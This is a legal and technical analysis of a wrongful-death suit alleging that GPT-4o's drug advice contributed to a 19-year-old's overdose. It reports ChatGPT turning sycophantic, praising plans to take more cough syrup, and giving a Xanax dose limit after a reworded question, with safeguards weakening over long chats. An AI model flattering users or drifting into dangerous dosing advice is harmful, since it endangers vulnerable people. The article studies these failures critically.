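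Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a person who takes on a task for someone else can be liable to outsiders if he should have seen that the task was necessary for their protection and then did it carelessly. The carelessness must also have increased the danger, or the person must have taken over a duty that the other party owed to the outsiders, or somebody must have relied on him to do the task. The natural argument against Altman is that he took charge of deciding when GPT-4o was safe enough to release, and that the public's safety depended on that decision. He could reply that he was doing his job as chief executive, and that any duty to users belonged to the company.

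Connecting the shortened testing to Sam's death is harder. The family needs to show that the missing weeks of testing would probably have revealed the behavior that harmed him, and that OpenAI would have fixed it. Red teaming aimed at cyberattacks or biological weapons might never have included a lonely student asking about kratom for months. OpenAI also had more than a year between the launch and Sam's death to notice the problem. That weakens the link to Altman's decision in May 2024, though it makes the company's conduct look worse.

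The argument about testing is in some tension with the rest of the complaint. The lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately instructed GPT-4o not to seem "judgmental" or "preachy" about drug use. If so, much of what happened followed from a policy that OpenAI didn't need more testing to discover. The best answer is that testing shows what a policy does in practice, since an instruction not to lecture people may look harmless until testers see the model plan a cough syrup high.

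The complaint also cites the departures of senior safety researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, left within days and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, later described "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Saunders's remark is the most directly relevant to testing. Sutskever's resignation proves little by itself because he had other reasons to leave, having joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier.

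Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes similar concerns from the last months of Sam's life, citing an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. This would fit the family's account of the company, but it is not evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o a year earlier.

### Wrongful death, the survival action and the stepfather

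The wrongful death claim and the survival action determine who can recover money and for which losses. Both depend on the claims above and add no new theories of what OpenAI did wrong.

In California, a wrongful death claim compensates relatives for the loss of the dead person's love, companionship and moral support, for any financial support they would have received, and for funeral costs, but not for their grief. Section 377.60 of the Code of Civil Procedure gives the right to sue first to a spouse or domestic partner and to children. If the person left no descendants, the right extends to whoever would inherit without a will. Sam was 19 and apparently had no wife or children, so his mother qualifies.

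Angus Scott's legal basis for suing is less clear, and news reports have not explained it. The statute covers some stepchildren who depended on the person who died, but it doesn't list stepparents, and marriage to Sam's mother would not be enough by itself. Scott would qualify if he had adopted Sam. He might also qualify if a court recognized him as a legal parent, which California law allows in some cases where a man took a child into his home and openly treated them as his own. The family's press release calls both plaintiffs Sam's parents, which could refer to an adoption or could be shorthand.

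He may have a stronger basis for suing in the survival action, which preserves the claims Sam could have brought if he had lived. The representative of Sam's estate can bring it, or, if there is no representative, the person who inherits the claim. A stepfather can be either, for example under a will. If Scott has no right to sue for wrongful death, his wife's claim would continue without him, so his right to sue affects his share of any award much more than OpenAI's potential liability.

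The survival action covers the harm Sam suffered before he died. California traditionally excluded damages for pain and suffering from these claims, but a temporary law, extended by the legislature in 2025, now allows them. Sam may have been deeply sedated for much of his last night, which could limit any award for pain and suffering. The family's lawyers might also try to include earlier episodes, such as the emergency of May 17.

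The survival action is valuable mainly because it lets the family seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and which relatives generally cannot get through a wrongful death claim in California. The family would have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety.

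To get punitive damages from a company, plaintiffs must also tie that conduct to an officer, a director or a manager with real authority over policy. Even if the separate claim against Altman fails, proof that he knowingly overrode safety staff as chief executive could therefore expose OpenAI itself to punitive damages.

### What the family wants

The family is asking for compensatory and punitive damages. Reports give no figure, and California does not allow plaintiffs to state one in a complaint for personal injury or wrongful death.

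They also want an injunction. PPC Land reports that it would require OpenAI to build fixed refusals for questions about illicit drugs into ChatGPT, end conversations automatically during medical crises, and display comprehensive safety warnings. Daily Journal describes the second demand as an automatic shutdown of conversations about illicit drug use. The difference could matter in an emergency. On May 17, ChatGPT began by urging Sam to get help, and a system that ended the conversation before giving that advice would have been worse.

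The family also wants OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent experts certify it as safe. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, lists a further demand that the AI model be removed from consumer use. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o, so an order limited to that model would change little for ChatGPT's users.

The Unfair Competition Law is the most natural basis for these orders. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the family can use a violation of another statute, such as the medical licensing rules, to show that a practice was unlawful. Under this law, courts can issue an injunction or make a business return money it took, but they can't award damages.

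A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice. A son's death does not meet that requirement by itself. A ChatGPT subscription fee might, if Sam or his parents paid it because they were misled about what ChatGPT could safely do. The family could therefore have a strong claim for damages and still lack the right to seek an injunction under this statute.

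## OpenAI's answer to the family

OpenAI has so far answered the family in press statements. In May 2026, Tech Justice Law's list of court cases showed the suit as active, with the complaint as the latest entry. OpenAI does not appear to have filed a public answer or demurrer (a motion arguing that a complaint fails in law) since then. A California defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, but the two sides can agree to extend the deadline, and a judge can suspend it while combining related suits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen M. Murphy did so for 12 earlier suits. A similar pause could explain the lack of a public court response here.

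Even a formal answer might reveal little, because California lets a defendant deny every allegation in an ordinary unsworn complaint with a single sentence, called a general denial. The defenses listed after it are usually a better guide to how a company plans to fight.

### What OpenAI told reporters

SFGATE sent OpenAI detailed questions before publishing its story in January 2026. The company declined to answer them on the record, but a spokesperson, Kayla Wood, emailed a statement calling the death "a heartbreaking situation". She said OpenAI's models "are designed to respond with care" to sensitive questions by giving facts, refusing harmful requests or handling them safely, and encouraging people to seek real-world help. She added that clinicians and health experts were guiding the company's work on recognizing distress.

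In May, after the family sued, OpenAI again expressed sympathy and made two new points. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available" and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". In a longer version of the statement sent to CBS News, OpenAI said that today's safeguards are meant to recognize distress, "safely handle harmful requests" and point people toward help offline. The company said it was still improving them "in close consultation with clinicians".

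Wood could hardly have made the point about an earlier version when she wrote her statement in January, because people were still using GPT-4o, the model the family blames. OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK. However, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times, and the exact version Sam used may already have been gone by January.

Much of the May wording fits a case about suicide or mental illness better than this one. A safeguard that identifies distress might have helped on May 17, when a friend reported a massive overdose. But in the published messages from Sam's last night, he asks a practical question about nausea and doesn't sound distressed. The relevant promise is therefore to "safely handle harmful requests", and OpenAI has not said publicly how ChatGPT should have handled his question.

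In these statements, OpenAI neither admits nor denies that ChatGPT gave the advice, that the advice was dangerous or that it contributed to the death. Android Authority reported that OpenAI "does not accept that ChatGPT was responsible", but supported this with a statement to Ars Technica in which OpenAI again described a heartbreaking situation and referred to an old model. The claim is the reporter's inference, though it is probably right given how OpenAI has defended other suits.

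Fox News reported, without quoting anyone, that OpenAI said its rules prohibit ChatGPT from offering detailed guidance on illicit drug use. Such a rule would help the company against the accusation of deliberately building a drug adviser. It would also make Sam's conversations harder to defend, because OpenAI would be conceding that ChatGPT should not have given him dosage information.

The company's strongest defense combines these statements with the refusals and warnings in the chat logs, especially the last night's warning about alcohol. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT as a replacement for a doctor, and it has since withdrawn the model Nelson used. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published before this suit, also asked the public to "reserve judgment" because first filings often leave out important circumstances.

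OpenAI has made the same point about medical care in at least one other case. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he suffered a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not designed to replace a health care provider, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

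People may foreseeably use a product in ways that differ from the company's description of it. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, according to Insurance Journal. SFGATE also recalled Altman's appearance on *The Tonight Show* a month earlier, when he described users who had typed in their symptoms and learned "what test to ask the doctor for". His account is consistent with OpenAI's position because it still involved a doctor, but a viewer could easily have taken it as encouragement to ask ChatGPT first.

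### The defenses OpenAI raised in the Raine case

OpenAI's response to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, is the best guide to what the company may argue in court. It filed that response in San Francisco Superior Court on November 25, 2025. OpenAI has not publicly adopted the arguments from that case against Sam's family.

In Raine, OpenAI did deny responsibility outright. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company's lawyers argued in the alternative that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to it.

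OpenAI did blame the dead teenager in its answer, as much of the coverage reported, but it made that argument as a fallback. Defendants routinely list every defense they might need, because they can lose the right to raise one later.

**Warnings and referrals.** OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This defense fits Sam's case well, because his logs contain refusals and several accurate warnings. Nobody has published a count of these, but a high one could impress a jury. What ChatGPT told Sam on the last night still matters more than the number of warnings over two years. The family alleges that it did not urge him to get medical help that night.

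OpenAI argued that the causes lay outside ChatGPT, citing what Adam had told the chatbot. He had written that he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that people around him had ignored him when he reached out to them.

The equivalent evidence about Sam is strong. He was asking how to get high on kratom before ChatGPT gave him any of the advice in the lawsuit, and he used drugs heavily. SFGATE reported that the toxicology report put his blood alcohol at 0.125 percent, about one and a half times California's legal limit for driving. He may also have taken 7-OH. OpenAI can argue that he would not have died without the alcohol, which ChatGPT had told him not to combine with Xanax, though more than one cause can be responsible for a death.

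OpenAI's filing listed "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Decoder reported that the company also said Adam had worked around its safety filters and disguised his intentions.

Sam sometimes did something similar when he presented questions as theoretical or softened his description of a dose. He could also be blunt, and ended his December 2024 question about lethal amounts with "dont dodge the question". In his May 31 question, though, he openly told ChatGPT what he had taken, how he felt and what he was thinking of taking next.

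Misuse is also a hard defense to prove in California. A manufacturer must plan for misuse that it can reasonably foresee. To defeat a product claim completely, the misuse must have been so extraordinary that it should be considered the only cause of the harm. OpenAI had written instructions for how its models should discuss drugs, so it would struggle to show that it could not have foreseen a college student's drug questions. Ordinary carelessness by Sam could still reduce the damages.

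OpenAI's lawyers in Raine pointed out that users must follow the company's usage policies, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, PC Gamer reported. They also cited a term under which users agree not to "rely on output as a sole source of truth or factual information".

Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking the rules "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". Sam's family could make the same objection. If ChatGPT answers a forbidden question warmly and offers to keep helping, a user has little reason to think he is breaking a rule.

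According to SFGATE, OpenAI's policies forbid using ChatGPT for illicit activities, self-harm or tailored medical advice. The ban on self-harm fits Sam poorly, because he was trying to avoid an overdose. Whether he broke the ban on illicit activities would depend partly on whether he had a prescription for the Xanax, and the published accounts don't include that. The rule on medical advice most closely fits a question about treating nausea. But SFGATE described the policies in January 2026, and OpenAI would need to rely on the wording in force when Sam was using ChatGPT.

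OpenAI has a stronger argument that its terms bound Sam than it has for Adam in Raine, because Sam was at least 18 during the drug conversations in the published record. Adam was 16, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

Even so, contract terms offer little protection against strict product liability. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a driver lost control of a new car and blamed its brakes. The California Supreme Court held that the dealer could not use limits in its sales contract to escape strict liability for the injuries. Terms can offer more protection against a negligence claim, although California courts generally will not enforce an advance release from liability for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care.

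The term about relying on ChatGPT might help OpenAI more as evidence that it warned users. In that term, OpenAI told users that the answers could be wrong, which is close to the warning the family says it failed to give. The family can reply that hardly anyone reads such terms, and that a sentence in a contract doesn't outweigh a chatbot's confident-sounding answers.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the Raines' original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. By December 17, the Raines had chosen to keep only part of that material sealed.

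This criticism is somewhat persuasive in Sam's case too, although SFGATE's reporters found the pattern the family describes before there was any lawsuit. The account of the last exchange would change only if the full record showed something quite different about May 31.

### What the "earlier version" reply answers

The family sued over what ChatGPT told Sam in 2025. A manufacturer that sold a dangerous car does not escape liability by discontinuing the model, and the same applies to GPT-4o if the family can prove it was defective. OpenAI's lawyers would surely accept this. The statement was for the press, and it mostly addresses the separate question of whether people using ChatGPT now face the same danger.

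Whether OpenAI's later models are safer still matters to the lawsuit because the family wants an injunction. California courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm and are reluctant to issue one over conduct that has ended and is unlikely to happen again. OpenAI can argue that nobody needs protection from a model it has already withdrawn. That argument is weaker against the demand to suspend ChatGPT Health, which the company launched after Sam died. In their press release, Tech Justice Law and the family's other lawyers said that "nothing has shifted in OpenAI's business practices", so new products could carry similar risks. Testing is needed to show whether later models do better, and OpenAI's statements to reporters include no test results on drug questions.

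The timing also limits how much credit OpenAI can claim. It kept GPT-4o in service for more than eight months after Sam's death, although it may not have known about the death for most of that time. In November 2025, while the model was still available, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI developer had called it "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behavior did not match its makers' intentions closely enough.

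### Whether a jury could hear about later changes

OpenAI's improvements could also become evidence against it. But under Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code, plaintiffs cannot prove negligence or "culpable conduct" by citing precautions that someone took after an event and that would have made it less likely. Lawmakers did not want companies to delay repairs for fear that a jury would treat them as an admission of fault.

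The rule does not apply to strict liability claims against manufacturers. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a passenger was hurt when an off-road vehicle plunged into a canyon. He blamed its aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to a stronger iron one. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch. The court reasoned that strict liability does not depend on culpable conduct, and that a company that sells thousands of vehicles is unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk thousands of lawsuits just to keep evidence out of one trial. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court applied the same approach to warnings that a manufacturer added after an accident.

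Sam's family has pleaded both strict liability and negligence. A judge could therefore admit evidence of a later change for the strict liability claims and tell the jury to ignore it when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent, though jurors may find that hard. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims will fail and the family will no longer be able to rely on *Ault*. They could still use a later change for other purposes, such as challenging an OpenAI witness who testified that a safer design was impossible.

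Federal courts exclude this kind of evidence from product defect cases too. The difference is unlikely to help OpenAI, because a company sued in its home state generally cannot move the case to federal court just because the plaintiffs live elsewhere.

The family would also need to choose the right change. Retiring GPT-4o proves little by itself, since companies replace old models for many reasons. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 would not have covered a 19-year-old. The trusted contact feature that OpenAI announced in February 2026 is a closer match. It lets adults name someone to be notified when they may need support. A notification might have alerted Sam's mother after the emergency of May 17, but Sam would have had to turn the feature on and choose her, and he had hidden most of his drug use from her.

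One change falls outside section 1151 because it came before Sam's death. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after deciding that it had made the model too flattering and agreeable, Gizmodo reported. The family can use the withdrawal even for the negligence claims, as evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem a month before Sam died. OpenAI can cite the withdrawal as proof that it acted when it found a fault. But the update cannot explain the advice Sam received on May 2, 17 or 31, because OpenAI had already removed it.

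## Whether ChatGPT's safeguards failed because of its design

In April 2024, ChatGPT refused to answer Sam's questions about recreational drugs. Ten months later, it warned him against a mixture with Xanax and within minutes gave him an upper limit for the dose. The family says OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep him talking, and that this design led to the drug advice. OpenAI has not publicly explained what happened in his chats. But its writing about how it trains its models and where their safeguards fall short suggests several ways a model that once refused to give drug advice can start giving it.

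### How a model learns to refuse

A language model starts by learning to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. SFGATE reported evidence that OpenAI's collection included years of Reddit threads, and Reddit users discuss drug doses in detail. A model at this stage has no tendency to refuse. If its training text covers how people get high on cough syrup, it can produce similar text.

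OpenAI then trains the model to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by other models. For a dangerous question, the ideal response may be a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

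This training makes a refusal the most likely reply to questions that resemble the ones in training, but it doesn't delete what the model learned about drugs, so a differently worded question can get a different reply. This may have happened on February 3, 2025, when Sam reworded his question about Xanax.

The April 2024 refusal probably reflected a trained tendency, although PPC Land describes it as consistent with "hard-coded content policies". OpenAI also uses classifiers, separate programs that check ChatGPT's responses and block some that break the rules. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was. Nobody has published evidence of whether a classifier flagged any of Sam's chats.

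Each new model needs its own refusal training, so OpenAI would have had to train and test GPT-4o to treat drug questions as the older model had. The family alleges that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to treat them differently, and cites the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, OpenAI instructed the model in these rules to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use, while acknowledging that "presenting information alone may be influential".

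OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists default behaviors that include "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and asking clarifying questions when necessary. ChatGPT apparently asked no clarifying questions when Sam asked about Xanax on his last night.

It is unclear whether the rules directly shaped the new model, though the timing suggests they did. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Spec* (2024) that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from documents it had already used in training. The line about not changing minds may or may not have been one of those parts. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' rules, notes that OpenAI revised the document in February and April 2025, so the rules also changed while Sam was asking about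 drugs. In the April version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. The instructions OpenAI gave to the people who wrote and rated GPT-4o's training examples would be better evidence for the family.

### Training on approval

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published its numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how the weight of each signal affects the result. Suppose a cautious reply to a drug question scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for approval, while a friendlier reply that includes a dose scores 0.5 and 0.9. If safety counts for 80 percent of the total and approval for the rest, the cautious reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.58. If safety counts for 40 percent,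 the friendlier reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.54. A lower weight on safety can therefore make a model more accommodating without anyone telling it to give drug advice.

A model can win approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate it instead of improving its answers, as Georgetown Law notes, and this can make it sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In its experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments concerned personal conflicts, so they aren't direct evidence about conversations on drugs, but they do show why a company that trains on user ratings should expect sycophancy.

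On April 24 and 25, 2025, a month before Sam died, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, in the company's words, made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT responded with "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

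OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and the next day began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account on May 2 explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some intended to make better use of memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

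OpenAI also described how it missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this "the wrong call".

According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it had withdrawn before ChatGPT gave Sam the May 2025 advice.

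The family therefore needs to show that the ordinary version of GPT-4o was also too sycophantic. OpenAI's explanation helps them, because the company wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The chats help too, particularly the one in which ChatGPT praised Sam's plan to take more cough syrup. If PPC Land's date of May 26 is right, that chat took place four weeks after the rollback.

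### What memory added

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about a user and adds them to the model's input alongside later questions. Chatting with a model does not normally retrain it. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on the content of past chats as well as saved notes, at first for paying subscribers.

IBTimes UK quotes a stored note about Sam describing "a major substance abuse and polysubstance abuse problem". A person giving advice would probably read this as a reason for caution, but its effect on a model depends on training. PPC Land quotes OpenAI's description of memory as a way to collect "details and preferences to tailor its responses". A model trained to tailor its answers might use the note to make drug advice more personal, as the family alleges.

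SFGATE reported that Sam's "prompt history was 100% full" and took this to mean that his earlier conversations heavily influenced the answers. The figure more likely refers to ChatGPT's limited space for saved notes. In that case, ChatGPT would have stored a lot about him, but the figure wouldn't measure how strongly any note affected a given reply. ChatGPT may also have had no room to save a new note about the emergency of May 17.

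OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. In August 2025, the company was still researching how to make safeguards hold across separate conversations.

OpenAI described one solution on May 14, 2026, two days after the family sued. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety work now writes short "safety summaries" of worrying earlier chats, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the share of safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases about harming others. The company keeps these summaries separate from ordinary memory, so it evidently saw that notes for spotting danger need different handling from those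 for personalizing answers. But the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Sam was trying not to hurt himself, so even this system might not have flagged his chats.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI published a description of weaknesses in its safeguards on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. OpenAI said the safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. It gave the example of a model that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks the rules.

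OpenAI did not explain the mechanism. A likely cause is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hours of casual drug talk, that conversation contains many examples of the model answering drug questions, and another answer fits the pattern better than a refusal. Long chats also cause problems in tasks unrelated to safety. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested models on the same tasks, given either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the information came in pieces, and models that made a mistake early tended not to recover.

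The family's lawyers instead blame GPT-4o's allegedly compressed context window, which would have cut off earlier warnings. GPT-4o could handle about 128,000 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), but in 2025 ChatGPT gave free users about 8,000 and Plus subscribers about 32,000. The lawyers' argument has some merit, since a ten-hour chat could exceed the smaller limit. But a larger window might not fix the weakness OpenAI described, because it would keep all the drug talk along with the warnings.

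The length of the chat is a good explanation for ChatGPT's answers on May 17, when it began with an urgent warning and drifted over ten hours into advice about tolerance. Sycophancy or the new wording is a better explanation for the February 3 exchange, although SFGATE mentioned length as a possible one. That exchange was short, and the answer changed within minutes. On May 31, Sam asked about Xanax only minutes after reporting his kratom dose. Unless that conversation had been going for a long time, its length probably had little to do with the answer.

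### What HealthBench measured

SFGATE reported that OpenAI had scored Sam's version of ChatGPT at 32% on "realistic" health conversations and 0% on "hard" ones. The scores come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, less than three weeks before Sam died. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The test has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, including a hard set of 1,000 that most models handled badly.

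Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes one reply. Another model, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. TechRound's *What is OpenAI HealthBench* puts the total at 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty for harmful content. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, according to OpenAI, as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

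A hypothetical checklist for a question like Sam's might give 10 points for telling the user not to combine the drugs, 8 for asking what else he has taken and 7 for explaining when to call an ambulance, and subtract 9 for suggesting a dose. A reply that warned against the mixture and then suggested a dose would earn 1 point out of 25, or 4 percent.

GPT-4o's 32% is therefore not the share of questions it answered correctly, and its answers on the hard cases could still include good advice despite scoring 0%, since penalties can cancel out the credit. Doctors also did poorly on this scale. The Decoder reported that in tests from September 2024, answers that doctors wrote without AI scored lower than those of the models available then. OpenAI cautioned that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies, so these scores are weak evidence of how they treat patients.

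In charts from August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had an error rate of 20.6% in high-stakes situations, based on criteria that several doctors had agreed on. The rate was 3.4% for o3, a slower model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, six weeks before Sam died.

Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher who works on another medical test, called the use of doctors' checklists "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. But the scores apply only loosely to Sam's situation. The 32% score is for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated several times by May 2025. HealthBench also grades a single reply in a prepared conversation, so it could not detect a problem that came from months of saved notes or ten hours of chat.

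### How later models score

Later OpenAI models do considerably better on HealthBench. The table combines charts that OpenAI published in August 2025 with figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models the company added to ChatGPT in August 2026. The last column covers only criteria that at least two doctors confirmed.

| Model | All conversations | Hard conversations | Doctor-confirmed criteria |
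|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 54.3 | 25.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 21.3 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 27.1 | 95.3 |

Most of the improvement had come by August 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly lower overall than the fast version of GPT-5 from a year earlier. Its advice may not be worse, because longer answers have more chances to earn points and OpenAI may have used different settings. OpenAI now adjusts for length, which raises Sol's overall score to 55.0 and its hard score to 31.4.

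Doctors' direct judgments also favor the newer models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access. The panel found that the model was less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for missing context, two of the faults in Sam's final chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that OpenAI's tool for clinicians scored 59.0 and doctors scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on clinicians' own work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0.

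These are OpenAI's own tests, and the complaint cites a study in which its system did much worse. PPC Land reported that researchers used 60 medical scenarios written by clinicians to generate 960 responses, and that OpenAI's system missed high-risk emergencies in more than half of the acute cases. It underestimated the seriousness of some cases involving respiratory failure, which is probably how Sam died. A model can do well on average across thousands of conversations and still fail often in the few where someone needs emergency care.

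Progress on long conversations has been uneven. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable in longer, difficult chats. But in August 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated long conversations about self-harm. The company said it had seen no such decline in trials with real users and would investigate the difference. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported large gains on tests of conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger becomes clear only from the wider context.

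### A design for engagement or a known limit

Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, calls ChatGPT "a product deliberately designed to maximize engagement" in Tech Justice Law's press release. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that "our goal isn't to hold people's attention" and that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks.

Some of OpenAI's documents support Jain. When OpenAI tries out a new version on a small number of users, it looks at their ratings, preferences and "usage patterns", which could include how often they come back or how long they stay. The Decoder described a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 in which the company treated "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. In Sam's chats, ChatGPT behaved as one would expect from such a strategy. It encouraged him to "keep texting away" and ended its last known reply by offering more help.

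A polite assistant would also offer more help, and popularity with users does not prove that OpenAI was trying to keep them online. OpenAI's rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the April update within days. ChatGPT carried no advertising in 2025, so Sam's many messages did not directly bring in extra revenue. However, heavy users may be more likely to subscribe, and a larger audience makes a company more attractive to investors.

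The history of GPT-4o's retirement fits both accounts. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025 and said the new model gave at least 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days, after many complained that they missed its warmth. It finally withdrew the model on February 13, 2026. IBTimes UK linked the decision to complaints about sycophancy, and Harrison Dupré noted that it came amid a series of lawsuits. Restoring a model that OpenAI's own tests showed to be less safe looks like putting customers' wishes first, but it might also have been a reasonable response to adults who had come to rely on the product.

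Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told SFGATE that building a model is "much more like growing a biological entity" than writing an app, and that its makers cannot yet find the exact reason for a failure. That supports the idea that the safeguards failed because of a technical limit. But he also said that competition had kept OpenAI from doing the comprehensive testing it would need to make ChatGPT consistently safe.

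The public evidence shows that OpenAI used people's approval both to train models and to decide whether to release them, but had no required test for the sycophancy this could cause. The family could build a good argument that OpenAI was careless on that alone, even though the evidence doesn't show that it set out to maximize Sam's time on ChatGPT. A technical limit is a weaker excuse when a company knows about it and hasn't tested how much harm it does.

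### The internal records that could settle it

OpenAI's records of GPT-4o's reward signals would be the most useful evidence. If any signal rewarded longer chats or more frequent visits, the family's account of engagement would be much stronger. The reports that executives saw before each release would show whether usage figures ever outweighed safety concerns. Training instructions on drug questions from before and after May 2024 would show whether OpenAI deliberately relaxed the refusals or lost them by accident. The date when employees first noticed that safeguards weakened in long chats would also matter, since OpenAI disclosed this only after Sam's death.

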